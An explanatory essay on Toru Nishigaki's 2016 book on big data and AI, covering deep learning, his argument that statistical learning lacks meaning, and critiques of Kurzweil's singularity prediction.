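# Toru Nishigaki's "Big Data and Artificial Intelligence" (2016) and its case against the singularity

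## The book, its author and its account of big data and deep learning

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence: Discerning the Possibilities and the Traps* (『ビッグデータと人工知能 可能性と罠を見極める』) is a book by the Japanese information scholar Toru Nishigaki, published in July 2016 in the paperback series Chuko Shinsho. Nishigaki explains to general readers how computers process very large data sets and how deep learning works, and argues that this kind of statistical learning does not lead to human-like intelligence. He also rejects the prediction of a singularity in 2045, and proposes that people use computers to amplify their own thinking.

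General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Calling it "human-like" means that the system also understands as a person does. The singularity is the predicted point at which machines become more intelligent than humans and then improve themselves beyond human control or foresight. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the date of 2045.

Nishigaki was born in 1948 and studied engineering at the University of Tokyo, according to the author note to his *AI人類学* (2026) (AI Anthropology). He started out as an engineer, working on computer systems at Hitachi and at Stanford University. He then held chairs at Meiji University, the University of Tokyo and Tokyo Keizai University, working in informatics and media studies. His interest in AI research dates from the 1980s, the decade of the second AI boom, according to the introduction to *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ*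 (Discern the True Potential of AI), Hitachi's series of interviews with him.

### Three booms

Japanese writers usually divide the history of AI into three booms with "winters" between them. In *第3次AIブームと企業におけるAIの活用* (The Third AI Boom and Companies' Use of AI), Nasuno (2021) dates the first boom from the 1956 Dartmouth conference to the 1960s. John McCarthy introduced the name "artificial intelligence" at that conference. Programs in this period worked by inference and search. They could solve mazes and puzzles, whose rules a programmer can state completely, but they failed on messy real-life problems.

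In the second boom, in the 1980s, engineers tried to supply what had been missing by putting specialists' knowledge into expert systems, programs that apply a large stock of rules taken from human experts. MYCIN, a famous early example developed at Stanford in the 1970s, asked the user a series of questions, identified the bacterium behind a blood infection and prescribed an antibiotic. It did worse than specialists but better than ordinary doctors. By the 1980s, Nasuno writes, two thirds of the thousand largest American companies reportedly used an expert system somewhere in their daily work.

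In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry held a conference to announce a national project for a "fifth generation" of computers, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. The plan was to combine very dense chips, databases, AI and new ways for people to interact with computers, so that machines would communicate and handle knowledge more like people. Gaines recalls in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the proposal at first shocked the West, and that Western researchers soon reoriented their own work to match it.

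Expert systems were limited by the difficulty of collecting and managing knowledge more than by the speed of computers. Interviewing specialists was slow and expensive. As the rules multiplied, some contradicted others. Systems that had to cover a broad subject also needed common sense, which engineers could never finish writing down. Few people in the industry seem to have foreseen that the boom would be over by the early 1990s. In *AI実用化の動向と日立製作所の取り組み* (1990) (Trends in Practical AI and Hitachi's Activities), Nishigaki's former employer declared that expert systems had entered an age of settled practical use in 1989, and described them as indispensable to corporate strategy.

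According to Katsuya Yamamoto's review, Nishigaki's 2018 book *AI原論* (Principles of AI) argues that the third AI boom brought no fundamental change of paradigm, though hopes had moved on to machines with minds and feelings. That judgement is open to dispute, because machine learning no longer requires people to write down the rules, the step at which expert systems had stalled. Nasuno cites the mathematician Noriko Arai for a view somewhere in between. In her account, the companies that succeeded with language stopped trying to store common sense and reason from it, and turned to probability and statistics. Such methods are right surprisingly often but can never be right every time, so she concludes that engineers got around the problem of common sense without solving it.

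### Japan in 2016

The third boom had begun abroad in the early 2010s and reached the wider Japanese public in 2016, the year of Nishigaki's book. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one (Nishida, 2017). Go had long been difficult for computers because it has far too many possible continuations to search. AlphaGo narrowed the search with neural networks, using some to propose promising moves and another to estimate which side would win from a given position. Markoff (2016), in *When Is the Singularity?*, reported that some people in Silicon Valley saw the match as a sign that thinking machines were about to arrive, but that most researchers disagreed.

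In *本書の問題意識と概要*, the introduction to a volume on the economics of AI, Isamu Yamamoto counted the articles in the morning edition of the business daily Nikkei that used the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. He found 107 in 2014, 1,096 in 2016 and 2,199 in 2018. Much of the coverage concerned jobs. Michael Osborne and colleagues at Oxford had suggested that AI could cause mass unemployment, and some forecasts put about half of all jobs at risk. Yamamoto objects that the Oxford estimates relied on machine learning researchers' subjective forecasts and left out the price of the machines and the new jobs that technology creates.

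The singularity had become a respectable topic by then. In *人類とICTの未来* (Humanity and the Future of ICT), Tsukamoto (2015) introduced a Japanese computing magazine's New Year special, subtitled with the question of whether the singularity was thirty years away. The Cabinet Office also set up a panel on AI and human society in May 2016, as Matsuo and Nishida noted that year in *人工知能と倫理* (Artificial Intelligence and Ethics).

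Nasuno compares how workers in Japan and the United States described AI in a March 2016 survey by Japan's communications ministry. In Japan, 27.4 percent described it as technology that gives computers a self or feelings, the second most common answer. That answer was not among the top three in the United States, where the most common, at 42.3 percent, was technology that performs functions of the brain, such as recognition and judgement, by a mechanism unlike the brain's. Only 26.3 percent chose that description in Japan. Nasuno concludes that illusions about AI were more widespread in Japan, though companies there were slow to adopt it. In a 2018 Cabinet Office survey, slightly under 11 percent of them used AI.

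### Big data

Big data means data sets so large that computers analyse them whole, usually for correlations rather than causes. It is usually described by its volume, velocity and variety. Sensors and the internet supply the data, and cheap computing makes it possible to analyse them. In their popular book *Big Data* (2013), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier described three resulting changes in method: statisticians analyse everything instead of a sample, put quantity before quality, and look for correlation before cause. Each change contains a trap, to use the word from Nishigaki's subtitle.

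A pollster who questions 1,000 people chosen at random can estimate a percentage to within about 3 points. The size of the country hardly matters, because the random error shrinks with the square root of the number questioned. But a group that makes up 1 percent of the population will contribute only about ten people to such a poll, too few to draw conclusions about. With records of everyone, an analyst can study even small groups. In practice, though, "everyone" tends to mean everyone who left a record. People without a smartphone are missing from smartphone data, and collecting more of the same data does not add them. A classic example is the 1936 poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which gathered more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt, who won by a landslide. The people who received and returned the ballots differed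 from the voters at large, and more ballots from the same kind of people would not have corrected the error.

Putting quantity before quality makes sense when errors are random. A translation program trained on a very large collection of careless web text can outperform one trained on a small, carefully edited collection, because the errors tend to cancel out and the regularities of the language remain. The approach goes wrong when the errors share a bias. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn how to talk from the public, and it was soon praising Hitler.

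A second case began in July 2016, the month Nishigaki's book came out, when the telecommunications company SoftBank introduced an assistant for its sales staff. Built partly on IBM's Watson system, it was supposed to advise them on about 2,500 products. Three months later hardly anyone in sales was using it. The manager in charge later admitted to Japanese business journalists that the team had imagined AI could do anything. SoftBank had plenty of information about its products, but very little of it was in the form the system needed. Nasuno reports that answering any question about that many products would have required an astronomical number of prepared answers for the system to learn from, so the company limited it to smartphones for business customers.

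The third change, from cause to correlation, has the widest consequences. Saijo (2025), in *ビッグデータやＡＩを正しく恐れよう* (Fear Big Data and AI Correctly), quotes an example from a 2017 book by the law professor Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, in which women of a certain age who buy unscented lotion, particular supplements and a large bag at about the same time are probably pregnant. A shop that wants to send out advertisements does not need to know why, because the correlation is enough for prediction. The customer may well object to what the shop has inferred.

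Correlation is not enough for anyone who wants to change the outcome. NLI Research Institute (2018) discusses a July 2017 programme by the broadcaster NHK, in which an AI system analysed some seven million items of data on Japanese society. One of the resulting messages was that people in their forties who live alone will ruin Japan, because suicides, among other things, rise when their share of the population does. The institute points out that a correlation does not necessarily indicate a cause. Hard economic times, for instance, could raise both figures, in which case persuading people to share a home would not prevent suicides. The risk of mistaking chance for a real relationship grows with the number of quantities compared. Among 1,000 unrelated quantities there are 499,500 pairs, and a test that accepts one chance correlation in twenty will wrongly treat about 25,000 of them as real.

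### Deep learning

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks that adjust their own internal features to fit data. A feature is a property of the input that a program measures to make a decision. In earlier machine learning, engineers chose the features. To find cats, for example, they had to work out how to measure pointed ears. Deep learning automates this work, which Nasuno describes as a craft that took years of knowledge and experience.

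A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 200 pixels wide and 200 high has 40,000 pixels, each with three colour values, or 120,000 numbers in all. The first layer of the network consists of many units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function that, in a common version, turns negative values into zero. With suitable weights, a unit gives a high output when there is an edge at a certain angle in its part of the picture, and a low output otherwise. The units of the second layer do the same with the outputs of the first, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner or a curve. Units in higher layers can respond to parts of objects, and those higher still to whole objects.

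No one sets these weights by hand. They start out random, and training consists of correcting them. The network produces an output, and the program compares it with the desired output and computes a single number for the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This procedure is backpropagation. Each weight *w* then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error *E*:

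new *w* = *w* − η × (∂*E*/∂*w*)

Here η (eta) is the size of the step. For example, a network with a single weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 gives an output of 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the desired output is 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With η at 0.05, the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. A real network repeats this for millions or billions of weights at once, over many examples.

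The idea behind deep learning was decades old. Researchers in the 1980s worked with networks of three layers, and the computation became unmanageable as the networks grew. Faster machines and large collections of labelled pictures later made larger networks practical. In 2012 a team under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, where programs learned from 1.2 million pictures labelled with 1,000 categories, and won by a wide margin. This was supervised learning, because people had labelled every training picture with the correct answer.

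Google's "cat" experiment of the same year used no labels during training. Quoc Le and colleagues described it in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012). They used 10 million still images of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. Their network had nine layers and about a billion connections, and it trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The network was trained to reproduce its own input, and the error was the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The researchers added a penalty that kept most units inactive most of the time, which favoured features that recur across many pictures, such as the faces and cats that are common on YouTube.

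Afterwards the team showed the network a separate set of labelled pictures and looked for single units that responded to one kind of object. One unit responded to cats' faces and identified them with about 75 percent accuracy, on a test where answering "no cat" every time would have scored about 65 percent. The best unit for human faces reached nearly 82 percent. These results were striking in 2012 for a system trained without labels. They are now of historical interest, as is the network's size of a billion connections.

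Press reports described the result as a computer discovering cats by itself. They left out the last step, in which researchers who already knew what a cat was used labelled pictures to search the network's units for the one that matched. The researchers supplied the name "cat" for features the network had learned from the data. In *AI原論*, Nishigaki denies that a network in this position has any concept of "cat".

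## Why Nishigaki says statistical learning does not lead to human-like intelligence

Nishigaki's reason for denying that the network has a concept of "cat" comes from fundamental informatics (基礎情報学), the theory of information he has been developing since the early 2000s. It starts from meaning for living things rather than from signals. He sets out its terms in *基礎情報学の射程* (The Range of Fundamental Informatics), a paper that predates the 2016 book, and applies them to deep learning in *AI原論* (2018). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

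1. Human intelligence rests on meaning, and meaning is what matters to a living thing.
2. Living things are autopoietic, which means that they continually produce the parts of which they consist. They are therefore autonomous: they make their own rules of operation.
3. Computers are heteronomous. Their rules come from outside, and so does the past data they work on.
4. Statistical learning sorts patterns without giving them meaning.

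Nishigaki concludes that statistical learning does not yield human-like general intelligence.

### Meaning and the three kinds of information

Nishigaki opens his paper by asking whether it is a contradiction to finish a thick book and complain of getting little information from it, a question that confuses even good graduate students. In the theory that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948, a message that arrives with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. One of eight equally likely messages therefore carries 3 bits, whatever its meaning. Engineers need such a measure to design telephone lines and networks. Nishigaki objects that it leaves out meaning, and that people later applied it to human conversation as if it included meaning.

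Nishigaki uses "meaning" to refer to significance, or value for a living thing, which covers more than a dictionary definition. Meaning comes from action. When a living thing does something that turns out to be useful, the choice joins a stock of meanings that guides the next choice. Nishigaki then distinguishes life, social and mechanical information, and the word "fire" can pass through all three.

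When a woman smells smoke in her kitchen, her brain changes in a way that depends on her memories, so a retired firefighter and a small child would respond differently. Nishigaki calls this change life information. When she thinks or shouts "fire", she describes it with a symbol that other people share, and it becomes social information. If she types the word into her phone, it becomes mechanical information. The phone stores the numbers 102, 105, 114 and 101 and transmits them by rules that don't depend on what the word means. It would handle "fine" by the same rules, with 110 in place of 114. In slides for a 2012 talk, *情報と心* (Information and Mind), Nishigaki defines mechanical information as social information considered only as symbols. He includes the letters that an ancient scribe copied, so mechanical information doesn't require a computer.

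When a neighbour reads the message and runs over, new life information arises in the neighbour. Strictly speaking, only the numbers were transmitted, and the neighbour supplied the meaning from memory. The three kinds are nested, so all mechanical information is also social, and all social information is also life information. Nishigaki therefore rejects the idea that information on the internet has no living meaning for people. Hashimoto (2011), in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, adds that social and mechanical information arise only through human observers. On this account, a reader can find a great deal of meaning in a computer's answer even though the computer meant nothing by it.

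The first premise plausibly explains where human intelligence came from, but it is less clear that intelligence still depends on that origin. For example, a proof about prime numbers does not help the person who finds it survive. Nishigaki could reply that value is broader than survival and that even abstract thought grows out of experience. He cites the psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld, who built on Jean Piaget's studies of children. In von Glasersfeld's account, a child first groups varied shapes under one abstract concept and later connects such concepts logically into a picture of the world. This explains how people come to do mathematics, but it does not show that every way of doing mathematics must begin with experience.

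### From the living cell to autonomy

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis in the 1970s for systems that produce themselves, and the living cell is the model case. A cell takes in nutrients, and its enzymes turn them into new enzymes and into the fats that form its membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react, so the reactions depend on the membrane they help produce. The cell constantly replaces its molecules but remains the same cell as long as this cycle continues. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars, and its machines come from other factories. Nishigaki calls such systems allopoietic, because they make something other than themselves and are made by something else.

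Varela treated autopoietic systems as a subclass of autonomous systems, those whose processes produce their own components. The step from autopoiesis to autonomy in the second premise therefore holds by definition. Nishigaki adds that an outside observer cannot predict exactly what an autonomous system will do, because the system sets its own operating rules by reference to itself. A heteronomous system follows rules that someone outside it has stated, so an observer who knows the input can in principle predict the output.

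Nishigaki's step from life to meaning is less secure. Yohei Nishida (2011), in *The Relationship between Autopoiesis Theory and Biosemiotics*, examines a possible contradiction between autopoiesis theory and biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things. According to the conference version on Sciforum, autopoiesis theory presumes only that life keeps operating. The definition allows a cell to keep producing itself without anything being a sign to it. Nishigaki connects life to meaning through usefulness. Sugar has value for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to go on living. That is a reasonable minimum for meaning, but understanding the word "cat" requires much more.

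The theory's founders disagreed about extending it beyond cells to larger systems. Maturana wanted to apply autopoiesis to societies, while Varela wanted to keep it for biological systems such as cells. *オートポイエーシス論* (The Theory of Autopoiesis), a chapter in Waseda University's repository, warns that it is a mistake to think the theory extends directly to social systems. Nishigaki's solution is his own model, the hierarchical autonomous communication system, in which the components are communications and one system can stand above another. In his example of a company meeting, employees can think whatever they like, but off-topic remarks are passed over, and the company eventually gets rid of people who make no other kind. The employees are autonomous from their own position, but they work like heteronomous systems when viewed from the company's.

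Autonomy then depends partly on the observer's position, which makes it a weaker way to distinguish people from machines. If a person can look heteronomous from above, perhaps a machine could be autonomous from its own position. Nishigaki can answer that a computer has no position from which to observe anything, but this assumes what he needs to prove. His argument from autopoiesis is stronger, because anyone can check that computers do not grow their own chips. A chapter from the publisher Keiso Shobo, *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま* (Between the Likeness and Difference of Humans and Machines), draws on Nishigaki's work and makes the same distinction between the two criteria. Its table gives both humans and machines a half mark for autonomy, in different senses of the word, and gives autopoiesis to humans alone.

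### Rules and data from outside

According to Katsuya Yamamoto's review, *AI原論* describes machines as open, heteronomous systems and living things as closed, autonomous ones. "Open" means open to observation. Engineers can copy every weight of a neural network, run it again on the same input under the same conditions and get the same output, but nobody can do this with a person.

Nishigaki argues that a learning machine is still heteronomous, even though it changes its own behaviour, because engineers fix what he calls its meta-rules, the rules by which its rules change. Training a neural network changes its weights, but the formula for changing them stays as the engineers wrote it. In a living thing the meta-rules change too, in ways that nobody outside it can observe or foresee.

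Nishigaki borrows a distinction from the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux. When someone throws a die, all six outcomes are known beforehand and each has a probability. The origin of life, by contrast, was not a known possible outcome before it happened. Nishigaki argues that machines are limited to known outcomes because they answer from a probability model of past data, whereas living things have to survive in situations nobody has met before.

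Programs that learn by playing against themselves are a good test of this. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned partly from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules of Go and began with random moves. At each turn it searched ahead, using its network's estimates of good moves and the likely winner. It then adjusted the network to better match the search results and the outcome of the game, and played again. After three days it beat the earlier version by 100 games to none. In *超学習する機械 ソーム ネットワーク* (Super-learning Machines, Somes, Networks), Hideo Kawamoto, a philosopher who works on autopoiesis, concludes that such programs learn in a way unlike any human's, and that people should regard them as a different intelligence.

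For such programs, the data does not come from outside. The claim about rules still holds, since people chose the game, the reward for winning and the method of adjustment. AlphaGo Zero could discover moves that no human had played, but it could not decide that some other game was more worth playing. Kawamoto notes that shogi programs hardly ever resign. They play on in hopeless positions because nothing in them corresponds to feeling beaten, and he finds this persistence impressive.

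A critic can also point out that engineers can let one program rewrite the training method of another, so that the meta-rule changes too, and that people did not choose their own hunger or fear of pain. A later chapter of the Keiso Shobo book describes human beings as both autonomous and heteronomous. Nishigaki can still say that nobody wrote the rules of a living thing, whereas every chain of rewriting programs begins with one that a person wrote. This difference in origin is real, but it does not limit what the later programs can do. Unpredictability does not distinguish living things from computers either, because a computer connected to a source of random noise is unpredictable but no more alive than before.

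### Patterns, concepts and symbols

The fourth premise concerns the cat network again. As Yamamoto summarises *AI原論*, Nishigaki holds that the network's classification merely happened to match a human one. He argues that concepts do not come from appearance alone. He gives the example of Japanese supermarkets, where *hamachi* is farmed yellowtail and *buri* is wild yellowtail. The two are the same species, and shoppers tell them apart by where they came from.

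The example shows only that pictures are not enough to learn the distinction. A statistical system that also learned from labels, prices and fishery records could make it, and present language models explain it easily. Nishigaki's best reply is that such a model has learned how people write about the fish but will never buy or eat it.

That reply relies on the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown characters, so the learner never reaches a meaning unless some characters connect to something other than characters. A computer that handles only symbols has the same problem. Kawamoto illustrates this with the word for zebra and a picture of a zebra, and says that layered networks can derive the general category from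 many individual pictures. Nishigaki would still consider this insufficient, because connecting a word to a picture only connects one pattern to another, and in his theory grounding requires someone to whom the zebra matters.

Tadahiro Taniguchi, a researcher in AI and robotics, felt strong sympathy with Nishigaki's theory when he came across it as a doctoral student. He too drew on Piaget and autopoiesis, and he concluded that symbols have to emerge and cannot be grounded afterwards. He has made his career with robots, so it is possible to accept much of the theory without giving up on building intelligent machines.

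Whether the cat network had a concept of a cat depends on what a concept requires. If sorting is enough, it had a weak one, since its best unit did only somewhat better than always answering "no". If a concept must also support inferences, for example that a cat will probably run from a large dog, the 2012 network had none, though today's models draw such inferences routinely. People supplied the network's label, but this proves little because children also learn the word "cat" from adults, although they have usually stroked a cat or been scratched by one as well. Nishigaki was right about the 2012 network on any demanding definition. For current systems, his denial depends entirely on requiring that a concept matter to whoever has it.

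The argument relies less on the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a difficulty in logic, where a program that reasons about an action needs to be told everything that the action leaves unchanged. Philosophers broadened it into the question of how a machine can tell what is relevant. In a story by Daniel Dennett, a robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It knows that the bomb is on the same wagon as the battery, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The designers build a second robot that checks the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still working out that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Living things have an advantage in judging relevance because their needs make some things stand out. This is close to Nishigaki's point about new situations.

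Kawamoto thinks people have the frame problem too. For example, when telephone fraudsters in Japan invent an emergency, their victims stop considering anything else. He also refuses to call the problem a defect of computers, and says their abilities develop differently from ours. Language models have made the problem less pressing in practice, because they can usually pick out what matters in a described situation without being given a list. Nishigaki could reply that this ability comes from the people who wrote the training texts. That is probably true, but the models can still use it to solve the task.

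### Whether ability needs meaning

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, a machine has a belief if one of its states does everything a belief does. The Keiso Shobo chapter lists the similarities between people and machines that support this view. Both draw logical inferences, copy information, learn from examples, carry out the calculations of a neuron and regulate themselves. The human body stays near 36 degrees whether the air is at 0 or 40, and an air conditioner does something similar for a room. McCarthy wrote in 1979 that one could ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. The cybernetician Ross Ashby used the word "alive" for his homeostat, a device of four boxes that returned to balance after a disturbance.

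Nishigaki can reply that an account on which refrigerators live and think is mistaken. His theory suggests that the mistake is to use "information" both for Shannon's signals and for what matters to a living thing, and then to conclude that machines and people have it in common.

A more modest functionalist can accept all this and still argue that general ability may require neither life nor meaning, even if only living things have meanings. Kawamoto comes close to this position when he writes that shogi programs win without knowing what winning is, and that a program can compose an excellent haiku without knowing what a haiku is. Nishigaki might answer that people still set the tasks and judge the results. That is true, but it does not limit how good the results can be.

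The objection exposes a gap in Nishigaki's argument. His premises are about meaning and life, so they imply that the machines will not understand. To conclude that they will not perform, he also needs the premise that no machine can handle unfamiliar tasks without meaning. His 2018 book can be read as accepting or rejecting this premise. He says that the usefulness of deep learning belongs to a different level from human concepts, which leaves room for machines that perform very well. Yet he also says that a machine running on algorithms cannot surpass humans, because it has no access to the truly new.

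In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. Their date was too early, and no computer had done so by 1968. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an earlier critic of AI, argued more broadly in 1972 that all intelligent behaviour involves human capacities that no one can program. He expected hardly any further progress in AI, but he was wrong about that.

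### The results of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is almost made to test the claim about performance. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. A supporter of Nishigaki could have cited that result as confirmation. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

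The environments are still puzzles with fixed rules and a score, while a person dropped into a foreign city faces a much more open problem. The developers also had eight months to prepare their models for this kind of task. But the games were unfamiliar enough that every leading model failed at them in March, and the scores would have stayed low if the models were generally unable to cope with unfamiliar tasks.

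Mathematics is a different kind of test, because past data cannot contain the proof of an unproved conjecture. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI.

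In Nishigaki's terms, a proof in Lean is purely mechanical information. The checker applies rules to symbols without using their meaning. The meaning comes from the mathematicians who care about waves and needles, and who had been looking for this proof for 35 years. A defender of Nishigaki could argue that the proof was already within the list of possibilities because the models recombined methods that people had invented. Most human proofs would then be within it too, so the distinction would no longer separate people from machines.

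These results are strong evidence against the claim that statistical learning cannot produce general ability, though they do not cover every kind of task. They do not affect the claim about understanding, because Nishigaki ties meaning to what matters to a living thing from its own point of view, so no score could show whether a machine understands. Critics may find a claim empty if no performance can count against it, but for Nishigaki this one has practical consequences. In *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, an essay on whether machines can have a *kokoro* (heart or mind), he uses the idea of autonomy to ask who should be held responsible for an AI system's wrong diagnosis.

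## The case against the singularity

Kurzweil's prediction is about what machines will do, so a machine that understands nothing could still fulfil it. Nishigaki therefore needs arguments beyond those about meaning. He rejected the 2045 date in the 2016 book, but the fullest account of his reasons is Katsuya Yamamoto's 2019 review of Nishigaki's *AI原論*, published in a philosophy journal of Yamaguchi University. Kaori Ishida also goes through Nishigaki's objections in *The Dissolution of the Self* (2018), but lists both books without saying which objection comes from which.

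### Kurzweil's prediction

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil bases the prediction on his "law of accelerating returns". He argues that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people make the next. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil finds the same pattern in genome analysis and communication speeds, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a series of articles from the advertising company Dentsu. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

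A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years. In the thirty years from 2015 to 2045, it grows by a factor of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the quantity doubles every two years, it doubles only fifteen times in that period and grows by a factor of 32,768.

Enthusiasts did not always distinguish the two rates. Dentsu-ho reported that Motoaki Saito, a Japanese supercomputer developer, told a "singularity summit" in Tokyo in September 2015 that performance had increased by a factor of a trillion between the first microprocessor in 1971 and 2011, and would have increased by a factor of 1,126 trillion by 2021. Those figures match doubling every year for 40 and 50 years. Single processors improved much more slowly. By 2011 they carried out roughly a million times as many instructions per second as the 1971 chip, a doubling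 about every two years.

The first of Kurzweil's two dates is 2029, for machines with human-level intelligence. The physicist Takuya Matsuda, who popularised the "2045 problem" in Japan, described this milestone at the Tokyo summit as general intelligence that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. But in his conference paper *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*, Matsuda (2014) gave 2029 as the year when AI would become conscious. A machine might well pass the test without being conscious, and Nishigaki's theory gives reasons to doubt only that machines will become conscious.

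The second date is 2045. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* summarises the prediction that computer intelligence will by then exceed that of all humanity a billion times. Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, not machines simply to leave people behind. He repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he writes that by the late 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect brains to computers, and human thinking will be largely nonbiological.

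A billionfold increase in computing power does not by itself produce intelligence, because a faster pocket calculator still only calculates. Kurzweil connects the two by treating the brain as an information processor. If it is one, engineers can find out how it works, rebuild it in software and run it on increasingly fast hardware.

### From computing power to intelligence

Nishigaki disputes this step in *AI原論*, arguing that a brain scientist looks at the mind from outside and so captures only one side of it. Even a good copy would not give Kurzweil what he wants, because the human brain is imperfect and a copy of it would be too. Nishigaki therefore sees a contradiction in trying to reach knowledge beyond humans by imitating humans.

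The contradiction exists only if the goal is perfect knowledge. Suppose engineers copied a good scientist's brain and ran the copy 365 times as fast. It would do a year's thinking in a day and still make the scientist's usual mistakes, but no human scientist could keep up with it. Nishigaki's argument works against a machine that knows everything, but Kurzweil's prediction requires only a machine that knows more than people do.

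Nishigaki also considers another route, a network of many specialised AI systems that exchange information through the cloud. According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki thinks such a network could come closest to a machine with a mind. He still denies that it would exceed human intelligence, because people write its rules. However, a system can exceed human ability even when people write its rules, as self-taught Go programs do.

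Nishigaki has a stronger case when he doubts that faster computers are enough to bring about the singularity, and some people who hoped for it agreed. Koichi Takahashi, an AI researcher at the research institute RIKEN, said in August 2016 that work on computer hardware and software alone would not lead to it, and that researchers would also have to understand how living things process information, according to Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命* (The Fourth Industrial Revolution from the Viewpoint of the Economics of AI). In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's newer book, Sam Kean asks whether a simulated brain would need only the connections between neurons or also the chemistry inside them, which would be much harder. Kean adds that food takes time to grow and drugs need testing on real bodies, however fast the computers are.

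Nakashima and Tsuda (2025), in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* (The Speed of AI Systems' Evolution Exceeds the Exponential), argue that Kurzweil's estimate is too low. They write that he counts the speed of chips but forgets that a denser chip can also hold a larger program. When the number of components on a chip of fixed size quadruples, neighbouring components are half as far apart, so a program that needs only local communication runs twice as fast. The chip can also hold a program four times as large, which can handle more than four times as much information. Nakashima and Tsuda say that the calculations graphics processors do for language models need only local communication, and conclude that overall improvement is an "exponential of the exponential".

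Gains in speed and program size do not by themselves produce faster-than-exponential growth. If density doubles every year, speed grows by a factor of the square root of 2 and program size by a factor of 2, so their product grows by the same factor each year, which is steeper but still exponential. Whether capability grows faster than that depends on how much more a larger program can do. The number of possible states rises from about a million for 20 bits of memory to about a trillion for 40 bits, but nobody would call the second memory a million times as intelligent. The argument concerns what chips could run, and Nishigaki's doubt about the step from there to intelligence applies to it as much as to Kurzweil's argument. Kurzweil had already claimed in a 2001 essay that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

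### Whether intelligence has one scale

People who say that machines will have a billion times humanity's intelligence are treating intelligence as a quantity, like weight. Kimoto (2019), in *「フランケンシュタイン・コンプレックス」再考* (The "Frankenstein Complex" Reconsidered), notes that Kurzweil never strictly defines the singularity. *AI原論* begins from a similar complaint. Nishigaki writes that intelligence is a vague idea and that people use the word for two different things: the practical ability of a living thing to survive, and the ability to reach absolute, universal truth. If the two have different purposes, an increase in one is not an increase in the other, and it is unclear what it would mean for machines to "surpass" people.

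Ishida turns this into a dilemma. If the goal of AI is absolute truth, imperfect humans cannot build it. If the goal is practical knowledge, the words for such knowledge are always somewhat vague, and the statements engineers write for a computer may contradict each other. The second problem affected expert systems, but it matters much less for language models, which learn from examples of how people use words.

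The Keiso Shobo chapter on humans and machines traces the single scale to a very old wish to build mechanical minds, which combined in the mid-twentieth century with the idea that both people and machines process information. Placing them on one spectrum then became commonplace. *シンギュラリティ：微動だにせず* (The Singularity: Not Budging an Inch), an essay in a Japanese computing magazine, objected to this in January 2015, before Nishigaki's book. It argues that comparison makes sense where there is one value to maximise, but that two people who taste the same grilled saury have different sensations, neither of which is better.

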